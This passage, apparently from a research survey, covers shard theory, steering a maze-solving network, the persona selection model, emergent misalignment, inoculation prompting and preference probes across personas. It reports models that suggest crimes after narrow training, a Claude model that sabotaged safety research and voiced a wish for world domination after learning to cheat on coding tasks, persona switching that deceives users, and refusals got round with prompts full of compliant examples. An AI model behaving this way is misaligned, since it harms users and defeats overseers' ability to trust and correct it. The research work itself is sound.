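
Turner and several collaborators looked for shards in a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks with a policy-gradient method, using 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps for each. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, anywhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15.

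*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes walked past it towards the top-right corner, and in some mazes did neither.

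To find out what determined the choice, they sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a decision square, the point where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They also dropped mazes with cheese in the original 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each of them increased. Mini and colleagues also left out each distance in turn:

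| Information used to predict the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Whether the mouse goes to the cheese depends most on how far the cheese is from the corner, which fits the idea that behaviour depends on resemblance to past rewards. In an earlier post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe one maze where the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and another where it wouldn't go two squares for cheese further from the corner.

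The two distances from the decision square separate the theories more clearly. An agent that values cheese and discounts later rewards should care how many steps away the cheese is, but not how close it is in a straight line through walls. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking whether straight-line distance still mattered after accounting for the number of steps. It did, as predicted, but the effect is small. Leaving out straight-line distance lowers predictive accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and on a second set of mazes, including it did not improve predictions in some versions of the analysis. Among the 13 networks trained with cheese regions of 3 × 3 or larger, the estimated effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

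The earlier post reported slightly different figures, 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%, from a different sample and with four predictors. The fourth predictor was the distance from the decision square to the corner. Turner and colleagues had expected the mouse to be less drawn to cheese when this distance was greater, but the estimated effect was the opposite. After further analysis, they treated that result as a statistical artefact.

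They had initially expected the mouse to have one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and had dismissed mazes where it did something else as exceptions. They later decided that its goals were richer than those two. Anyone fitting a two-component mixture could make the same mistake without noticing, because the method would treat the exceptions as noise.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

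The activations about halfway through the network form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 whose positive values followed the cheese when they moved it.

They tested these channels by running the network on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect behaviour largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

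A second measurement gave a weaker result. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it could be anywhere. Doing the same to 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner and colleagues had expected a bigger contrast, but point out that an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares.

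The best-known result came from changing a single number. In channel 55, the researchers set one of the network's 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct move along the direct route to a target and computed the geometric mean:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

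In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A value of 0.647 on a ten-step route means about a 1.3% chance of completing it without a wrong move, so the edits did not reliably control the mouse. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the team didn't find.

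The researchers also edited the whole layer. They recorded its activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the second set from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector throughout an episode, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The vector worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The most likely explanation is that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one location, and adding it does little because the network already detects the cheese.

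They built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding that vector drew the mouse towards the corner, though subtracting it didn't push the mouse away. Combining the two edits made the mouse ignore the cheese and drew it more strongly to the corner.

### Whether the mouse has heuristics or goals

A reader of the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only represent a belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. According to this reply, any motivation must eventually break down into parts that don't look motivational.

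That is a fair account of how the team used the word, but it doesn't settle which description is right. If an agent had a single goal of reaching cheese and a map showing where the cheese was, we could redirect it by editing the map, and the edits to the mouse look much the same. Stronger evidence comes from the mouse's tendency to ignore edited locations far from the corner, as it did with real cheese. A simple cheese-seeker would go wherever its altered map showed cheese.

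The experiment also couldn't include the test that best separates a habit from a goal, which is to block the mouse's route and see whether it takes another. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and blocking it would leave even a determined cheese-seeker with no way round. A maze with two routes to the cheese would be more informative. The mouse's skill in unfamiliar mazes still shows that it learned more than a fixed list of turns, since it has to work out which corridors lead towards the corner or the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe it as having "multiple context-dependent goals", which is closer to a mixture of goals than a collection of reflexes.

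This early result came from a small network with no memory, in a simple environment. It is decent evidence that reinforcement can give a network several attractions whose strength varies with context, but much weaker evidence that the same happens in larger agents, which can remember and plan.

### Is the theory too loose to test?

We can describe any policy as a collection of heuristics of the form "in this context, do that", just as we can always write a reward function that gives +1 for whatever the agent does. So such a description is not evidence that the agent lacks an overall goal.

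*Disentangling* raises a related problem with the definition of a shard. If a shard is a set of computations that helped the agent get reward in the past, then saying that reinforcement strengthens shards nearly repeats the definition. *Disentangling* also reports difficulty extracting predictions that are both falsifiable and surprising for agents trained with policy gradients, and notes that Turner himself thinks it may have been a mistake to call shard theory a theory. Shard theory might still be useful as a habit of asking which computations training would actually strengthen.

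The maze study is a partial answer, since Turner's prediction about straight-line distance could have failed. A stronger answer would be to predict, from the agent's training history alone, which features of a new environment will trigger which behaviour, and how strongly. Udell hopes for such predictions but admits that the attempt will probably fail. He also says the theory doesn't explain well how adults get better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment, even though the brain's reward circuits have no access to their improved understanding.

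The question remains open. In March 2026, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* still called for a re-evaluation of shard theory, now that models' written reasoning gives an imperfect view of how they reach decisions.

### Planners that use values everywhere

Another objection is that some agents evaluate possible futures directly, so a value can affect decisions far from the context where the agent learned it. *Disentangling* mentions MuZero, a game-playing system that seems to search for actions it predicts will have high value. In the researcher Steven Byrnes's account of the brain, a thought generator produces thoughts, and the brain selects among them by how much better than expected they seem.

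In a comment on LawrenceC's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), Byrnes agrees that evolution could have hard-wired only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. But he divides disgust into an innate reaction, a learned model of the world, and a learned connection between the two. He compares this connection to an extra output attached to the world model. If he is right, a person could feel disgust at anything they can think about, including a plan they have never tried. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, reaches a similar conclusion from psychology and neuroscience. Conditioning depends heavily on context, but top-down influences in the brain may make people's values less local than shard theory suggests.

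A reply to *Disentangling* accepts that systems such as AlphaZero use a learned evaluation while they plan, but distinguishes using an evaluation from aiming for a high score. For example, a chess program can score positions while aiming to threaten the opponent's queen. The reply adds that agents usually have an internal evaluator because a designer put one there. I find this persuasive as an argument that agents needn't pursue high scores for their own sake. It gives less support to the view that values stay local, since a planner that can model distant situations can apply the same evaluation to all of them.

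How to predict an agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on its design and training. The case for local heuristics is strongest for an agent like the mouse, which reacts to one picture at a time, and weaker for an agent that predicts and compares the results of its actions.

### Pressure towards a single utility function

An agent that starts out as a collection of heuristics may not remain one. Suppose an agent will trade one diamond for one ice cream in a kitchen, but three ice creams for one diamond in a mine. A trader could buy three diamonds from it in the kitchen for three ice creams, then sell one back in the mine for the same three ice creams. The agent has followed its preferences in each place and lost two diamonds. It could avoid such losses by using the same exchange rate everywhere. Consistent exchange rates across everything it might want begin to resemble a utility function.

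Training might push in the same direction. An agent that keeps abandoning one plan for another finishes neither, so reinforcement should favour computations that support the same plan. An agent with an explicit goal could also work out new heuristics in an unfamiliar environment, where its old ones might be useless. *Disentangling* suggests that once an agent plans competently for a few outcomes closely tied to reward, it may unlearn heuristics that interfere with its planning. A small change in the few remaining goals could then change its behaviour enormously.

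LawrenceC makes a version of this argument about reward itself. As developers train agents on a wider range of tasks, fewer stand-ins for reward will work in all of them, so agents that pursue imperfect stand-ins should lose out to agents that pursue reward directly. One commenter replied that training can reinforce only what the agent has done. If a glitch in a video game gave a huge reward for 300 precise actions in a row, the best policy would exploit it, but an agent that never happened to perform the sequence would never learn it. The same commenter still estimated about a 60% chance that agents give reward itself at least some weight in their decisions, and a 2–5% chance that they decide mainly by something very close to reward.

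In reply to the coherence argument, Turner says that utility works more like a contextual yardstick than a target. The agent uses it to make trade-offs, such as between a chance to eat ice cream and a chance to make diamonds, and doesn't have to search everywhere for the highest possible score.

He is right that the agent can protect its diamonds by valuing them at two ice creams in both rooms, without setting out to fill the world with diamonds. But it can't set that exchange rate independently in each room, because the trader exploits any difference between them. The pressure for consistency applies wherever choices in one context affect what the agent has in another. If nothing carries over, the agent can keep incompatible preferences indefinitely without losing anything. A chat model that plays different characters in different conversations may be in that position, as long as the conversations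 don't affect each other.

### Bargaining between shards

Udell describes another way that many shards could become something like one utility function. Large shards share a brain and a body, so each can get more of what it favours by taking the others into account. In his example, someone turns down the best law school that accepted them, despite the money, because they expect the school to strengthen an egotistical side of themselves that they dislike. Their other values prevent the change while they are still strong enough to do so. Similarly, someone with a drinking problem may stay away from bars because the desire to drink takes over once they see one.

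Udell argues that if shards bargained perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it maximised a blend of their utilities, and that poor bargaining would produce the kind of back-and-forth we see in the drinker. *Disentangling* describes a further step, a "values handshake", in which shards that understand one another divide up the future according to each one's chance of winning a fight. Fixed weights of this sort could give a single reward function, but a bargain that always put one shard's concerns first generally could not.

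This matters for safety because training that only partly succeeds might still benefit people. Udell hopes that if an agent learns some human values along with many strange ones, the human values will shape part of the outcome. An agent that maximised a single, slightly wrong goal might leave people with nothing.

The hope depends on some shards becoming able to plan and to represent the others, and nobody has explained well how that would happen. The "left on red" heuristic doesn't model other heuristics and can't bargain with them. As far as anyone has found, the same is true of the mouse's attractions to cheese and to the corner. It also isn't clear why training would produce several such planners instead of one. *Disentangling* judges that the handshake idea goes well beyond what the formal theory and the evidence support.

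### Triggers, strengths and training history

If an agent is a collection of contextual heuristics, we should not expect it to have a single goal. A useful description of the mouse's goals would list what attracts it, how strongly each thing attracts it in different situations, and where the cheese was in training. We could measure the strength of each attraction by changing one feature at a time, for instance by moving the cheese further from the corner while keeping the number of steps to it constant.

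Training history helps predict a network's behavior in ways the reward function alone cannot. All 15 networks received the same reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, so a person who knew only the reward would have made the same prediction for all of them. But the two networks trained with cheese in the smallest regions did not pursue it outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, while the network trained on the full 5 × 5 region often did.

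A reward function fitted to behaviour has a similar weakness. In the 5 × 5 network's training mazes, the cheese was near the corner, so the mouse's attractions to cheese and to the corner led it to the same area. Someone who watched only those mazes could reasonably conclude that the network valued cheese, and more data from them wouldn't have corrected the mistake. With the cheese elsewhere, that conclusion would have been wrong in 28.6% of the mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two.

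Bargaining between shards doesn't remove the problem. Udell points out that it would aim for a common policy that satisfies each shard in the contexts where that shard is active. This doesn't determine what the policy does in a context that activates none of the shards, so an investigator could describe every shard correctly and still have no basis for a prediction there.

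## Personas in language models: one set of preferences or many

The network that steered the mouse began with random weights, so everything that attracted the mouse came from its training in mazes. A chat model can already play many characters when post-training begins, so what it pursues in a given context might depend on which one it is playing.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already simulate, and that someone who uses a chat model is mostly dealing with that character, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chat models, and they credit the idea to several earlier writers.

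### How training and prompts select a character

In one example story, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A model can't continue the story well unless it represents what each character wants and knows. Predicting other text well also often requires working out what sort of character is speaking.

Post-training then provides evidence about what the Assistant is like. Whenever the model trains on a reply, characters who would have given that reply become more likely, and characters who wouldn't have given it become less likely. We can write this as Bayes' rule. Let $z$ be a character, and let the training data $D$ consist of messages $x_i$ with replies $y_i$:

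$$P(z \mid D) \propto P(z) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

A new prompt $x$ is further evidence about the character, so the probability of a reply $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_z P(z \mid x, D)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

This is a mixture like the ones researchers fitted to mice by expectation-maximisation, but its components are characters instead of reward functions. A character has knowledge, beliefs and a way of speaking as well as preferences, so all of these can change together when the context changes. *R$^2$A* (2026) gives much the same equation and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. It adds that a model need not have a separate module for each, so the equation doesn't imply that we could find a distinct part of the network that selects the persona.

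Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. The helpful character would slip a security flaw into someone's code 1% of the time, and the malicious one would do it 50% of the time. A single training example with an unrequested flaw raises the probability of the malicious character to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Although the training data contain only code, the model's behaviour should change wherever the two characters would behave differently.

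According to Marks and colleagues, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than one character who is the same in every context, and the conversation so far narrows that range. A user can sometimes get around a model's refusals by filling the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. On this account, the examples work because they are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies. "The Assistant's preferences" may therefore mean a range of preferences that varies with the prompt.

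### Evidence from narrow training

The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also produced it by training models on incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

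The model's suggestion to rob a bank makes more sense if training on bad advice about cars made it more likely to enact someone who would give bad advice on purpose. If training only strengthened the specific behaviour in the data, the result should mostly be more bad advice.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning instead of example replies. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, using only a score that was higher for incorrect answers. It also became broadly misaligned. Because a score carries much less information than a written reply, they suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model. In its reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The versions rewarded for incorrect answers sometimes mentioned other characters instead, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

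They also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly controlled misalignment, and named the most powerful one "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. About 200 harmless training examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code, which suggests that the helpful character had become less likely but had not disappeared.

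Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. By strengthening individual features, they got previously well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the claim that the characters come from pre-training, but it doesn't prove that those stories created the features.

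The evidence for whole characters is weaker than the evidence for traits. A feature for toxicity can affect thousands of answers without being part of any particular character, just as the mouse's attraction to the corner affected its route through thousands of mazes. We would also expect a contextual heuristic to vary in strength and influence many decisions.

It can also be too easy to explain a result by choosing a suitable character after seeing it. Suppose we add a careless programmer to the earlier example, with a starting probability of 5%, who leaves flaws in code as often as the malicious character does. The careless programmer will remain five times as likely as the malicious one, however many flawed examples the model is trained on. We would then expect a sloppy Assistant with no interest in crime, and the persona selection model would have fitted that result too.

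Other cases more clearly favour an explanation in terms of personas. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained on archaic bird names and then claimed that the United States had 38 states. It is hard to think of a common kind of speaker, other than someone from the nineteenth century, who would do both. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to act like the good Terminator of the second film acted like the evil one from the first when the researchers told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. A reward function fitted to the model's behaviour in training would not have predicted this change, but someone who knew the films could have.

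### Changing what the training examples imply

If a model learns about the Assistant's character from its training examples, we should be able to change what it learns by giving the same reply a more innocent explanation. In the earlier example, if both characters would include a flaw 90% of the time when a user asked for one, the probability of the malicious character would stay at 1%. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, the desire for world domination did not appear. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

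In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a general version of this method. They put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of their training examples and removed it before testing. This substantially reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of cheating to get a high score, and unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. The models still learned the narrow behaviour each dataset taught.

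The persona account easily explains the first two, but the third is harder. One of the unpopular tastes was for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is not obviously malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the data as evidence of malign intent, and that the prompt provides another explanation for the data.

Inoculation also works when no change of character seems to be involved. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When they included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt.

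The researchers tested this explanation with invented associations. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reply in capitals when its system prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. A prompt that relied on one of these associations could inoculate the model after this training but not before. Inoculation apparently depends on which behaviour the model already associates with the prompt. It is therefore good evidence that a model's behaviour in one context can be trained without spreading to others, but only modest evidence that the model is learning about a character.

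Inoculation doesn't entirely remove the unwanted behaviour. Several system prompts still brought out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. One was "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for malice and did not appear in the training. Tan and colleagues can't fully explain this result. In terms of the mixture, inoculation may have made the malicious character unlikely under ordinary prompts but left it available under others.

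### Who has the goals

The persona selection model leaves open whether the characters account for everything the system pursues. Marks and colleagues discuss three broad possibilities.

People who suspect that a hidden agent lies behind every persona often picture it as a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. Similarly, an actor playing Hamlet could make the prince argue for higher pay for actors, and knowing Hamlet well would not help the audience predict that speech.

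At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. The Assistant is a character in the simulation and may have goals, but the network has none. A less strict version of this view allows for simple additions, such as a filter that blocks certain content whichever character is speaking.

An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that selects which persona the model enacts. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking, and the model can enact a comedian, a tutor and a storyteller. A typical user loses interest in each of them after about ten messages. None of the three has a preference about how long the conversation lasts, and the tutor readily ends it once the user has understood the lesson. But training has also produced a mechanism that estimates how bored the user is and switches personas when the estimate gets high. The user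 now stays for about thirty messages.

The system as a whole works towards engagement, although no persona has that goal. The tendency comes entirely from $P(z \mid x, D)$, the term in the mixture equation that determines which persona speaks, rather than from $P(y \mid x, z)$, which determines what each persona says. If we fitted utilities to the comedian, the tutor and the storyteller separately, we would not find a preference for long conversations in any of them.

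Marks and colleagues describe a similar route to deception. In their example, a model has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. A company trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would truthfully say he didn't know, but the user would still be misled about what the model knows.

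They expect a router to be much less sophisticated than the personas it chooses between, and they expect its apparent goal to be fairly predictable from the training. For example, a boredom detector couldn't make long-term plans to keep the user's attention, and it might stop working in conversations unlike those in training.

### Evidence about an agent behind the personas

One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.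 The bias towards the preferred task held across many variants, while the same model before post-training typically gave heads and tails about a 50% chance each.

A neutral simulator of users and coins would not favour either side. The result might mean that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, which would fit the shoggoth view. It might also mean that post-training made the Assistant's traits more likely in all the text the model produces, including text by other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles which explanation is right.

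They give a reason to expect personas to account for most of what current chat models pursue. Pre-training has already produced a flexible way to simulate people with many different goals, and adapting that in post-training is probably easier than building a new agent. But networks can also learn to pursue goals without simulating characters, as game-playing programs do when they learn chess from scratch. Longer and more intensive post-training has more opportunity to produce such goals in language models. Anthropic's summary lists this possibility as one of two open questions. The other is how much of present behaviour the persona account leaves out.

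*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses what exactly we should credit with beliefs and desires. One candidate is the model, and another is the series of computations that produces a single conversation. The main objection to both is that they behave inconsistently, so no coherent set of mental states would explain what they do. A persona is more consistent, and some personas seem to have dedicated mechanisms. These include the Assistant and the "evil" persona of emergent misalignment, which can appear without a prompt that asks for it. This is a good reason to describe preferences persona by persona, but it doesn't rule out a shoggoth, a single agent with its own preferences that plays all the personas, because such an agent would also look inconsistent as it switched between them.

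### Finding preferences in a model's activations

To find out whether personas have anything in common, we need to look at how the network represents their preferences. Gilg and colleagues did this for the task choices described at the beginning, which Gemma-3-27B made as the Assistant and as Damien Kross. They also studied a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token by a long list of numbers, its activations. Gilg and colleagues recorded the activations $h$ at the end of a message that contained a single task, just before the model would reply. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

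$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot h + b.$$

They chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probe's score $\hat{\mu}$ matched the task's fitted utility for the Assistant as closely as possible. They call $w$ the preference vector. They used 4,000 of the 6,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it, and 1,000 to test it.

On the test tasks, the probes' scores correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. A probe could do well by learning that the Assistant likes stories and dislikes crime, so the researchers also tested the probes on topics left out of training. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. For comparison, the researchers trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into numbers representing its content. This probe was less accurate than the ones on Gemma and Qwen.

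These results don't show whether the probe tracks a property of the task, such as harmfulness, or how the model evaluates the task. To separate the two, Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the help of a language model. They gave Gemma both versions with a reply already filled in, first with Gemma playing the Assistant and then with it playing Damien Kross. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average score for harmless ones.

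| Probe | Under the Assistant | Under Damien Kross |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe was trained only on the Assistant's choices, but it scored harmful tasks higher under the Kross prompt. The text encoder received the same conversations, including the Kross prompt, and its scores moved in the same direction without changing sign. The sign also stayed the same under a prompt for Aura, an AI character who believes it has inner experiences, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

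The comparison with the encoder is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The encoder's scores did change sign in some other tests, such as when a prompt told the model to lie and the probe had to separate true statements from false ones. The reversal for harmful tasks appeared only in Gemma, and only after the filled-in reply. In Qwen, the Kross prompt narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks but did not reverse it.

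Smaller changes to the context give stronger support. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only the last sentence, for example from finding TED talks on AI fascinating to finding them painfully dull. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the changed sentence had the largest difference in probe score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. In another test, the prompt included two preferences that conflicted on the task, such as loving mathematics and hating cheese when the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify how to weigh the two preferences, but changes in the probe's scores still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

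### Whether different personas use the same representation

Gilg and colleagues next applied the Assistant's probe to six other personas in Gemma: Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. Kross is the most useful case because his preferences differ most from the Assistant's.

The probe's scores had a correlation of +0.243 with Kross's utilities. They predict those utilities only weakly, accounting for about 6% of the variation. But if the probe had learned only which tasks the Assistant likes, the correlation should have been negative, at about −0.146, the same as between the Assistant's own utilities and Kross's. If Kross's preferences were in a part of the network that the probe didn't measure, the correlation should have been close to zero.

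The result also holds beyond the Assistant and Kross. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than we would expect from the similarity between the two personas' utilities. The average correlation was about 0.44. When they trained probes on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.71.

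However, the probes' scores didn't fully shift to match each new persona. Excluding the Assistant, a probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona it was tested on, and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker therefore gives scores that are still closer to the mathematician's preferences than to the slacker's.

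To test whether the preference vector influences choices, the researchers added it to the activations for one of the two tasks Gemma was choosing between and subtracted it from the activations for the other. As they varied the direction and strength of this change, the chance that Gemma would choose the first task went from about 1% to 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The Assistant's vector also moved the average chance for the other six personas from about 5% to 95%.

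The vector is unlikely to simply represent obedience to the persona prompt. When the researchers strengthened it for a harmless task, Kross chose that task over a harmful one, against his prompt. In open-ended conversation, strengthening the vector raised Kross's average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength. The same change inside the network therefore affects the two personas differently, as we would expect if it strengthens whatever the persona favours.

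### A shared way of preferring

The simplest description of these results is a single utility function that takes the context as an input. Write $h(t,c)$ for the activations that task $t$ produces in context $c$. The utility is then

$$u(t,c) = w \cdot h(t,c) + b.$$

The weights $w$ stay the same for every persona, but the persona changes $h$ and therefore which tasks get a high score. If each persona instead had a separate module, each module would need its own weights, and there would be no reason to expect the Assistant's weights to predict or control Kross's choices.

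This account is more informative than a reward function that can depend on the whole context in any way, since such a function could assign unrelated numbers to the same task under different personas. A rule fitted to one persona makes predictions about another, and those predictions could have been wrong.

Personas can represent preferences in the same way and still have different preferences. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes characters who ran on the same model and differed only in their persona descriptions. Their core advice was the same, but the details varied. When someone asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character described as an advanced physics student volunteered that computers give a slightly different answer. The agreement may reflect a shared disposition, but the characters also had the same knowledge, which alone could produce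 a lot of agreement.

Some of the evidence against full sharing comes from Qwen, the larger model:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities on new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Harmful tasks score higher under Kross | Yes, after a filled-in reply | No |
| Change in chance of choosing a task when strengthened rather than weakened | 94 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

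The probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, but steering with it barely changed Qwen's choices. Gilg and colleagues tested steering on Qwen with only ten pairs of tasks, and they point out that Qwen sends different tokens through different parts of its network, which may make steering less effective.

They also trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist by adjusting its weights rather than only prompting it. The Assistant's probe failed to predict the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), and the sadist's probe failed to predict the Assistant's (+0.05). In a much smaller Llama model, probes did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into the weights, including a misaligned one. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep preferences separate, or training a new character into the weights may sometimes create new internal mechanisms. With so few models, we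 can't tell which.

Even in Gemma, the vector is only part of how the model chooses. When the researchers removed it from the activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, so the model apparently has other ways to arrive at the same choice. Similarly, channel 55 was not the only source of the mouse's attraction to cheese.

### Why an underlying goal could still exist

If one agent were behind all the personas, we might expect its preferences to appear under each of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for this in the probes' errors. After accounting for the persona each probe was trained on and the one it was tested on, they checked whether the remaining pattern resembled any other persona's preferences. It resembled the mathematician's most, followed by the Assistant's, which were about level with Aura's and the strategist's. They found no clear sign of a preference that stayed the same under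 every persona.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the Assistant has a special place in a model's internal representations. This finding is about how a model recognises text as its own, and the Assistant could be the standard for that recognition without pulling other personas' preferences towards its own.

The search for a common preference covered a narrow range of choices, since nearly all the tasks were ordinary chatbot requests, along with some harmful ones. An agent that cared about avoiding retraining, for example, might have no reason to prefer writing a poem to solving an algebra problem, and could leave the choice to whichever persona it was enacting. If it always did so in these tests, its measured utilities would be the same as those of a network with no goals of its own. The shared vector is also compatible with such an agent, which might use one method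 to work out what each persona would choose.

The experiment is even less able to detect a router, a mechanism that might, for example, switch from the tutor to the comedian to keep a user's attention. Gilg and colleagues set the persona with a prompt before measuring the model's preferences, so the model never had to select a persona.

If someone did find a goal that lasted across personas, it would also be difficult to establish that the goal was the model's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses this problem for models that deceive people. Its experiments can provide evidence of a mechanism that causes the deception, but the objective behind the deception might still come entirely from the training and the prompt. According to the paper, no existing experiment can distinguish such an objective from one that is the model's own.

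## What can be inferred about goals from behaviour when the context varies

When an experiment finds no lasting goal behind a model's personas, the model may have none, or it may have one that its choices in the experiment didn't reveal. To tell which, we need to know what behaviour can reveal even with unlimited data. A reward function is identifiable if such data would determine it, apart from changes that never affect behaviour. The main theorems cover agents whose reward function stays the same in every context, and even for those agents, behaviour can leave much of the reward function undetermined.

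### What one context leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Like a Boltzmann agent, it takes every action with some probability and favours better ones. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$, meaning the total reward and bonus the agent can expect from there on. Then

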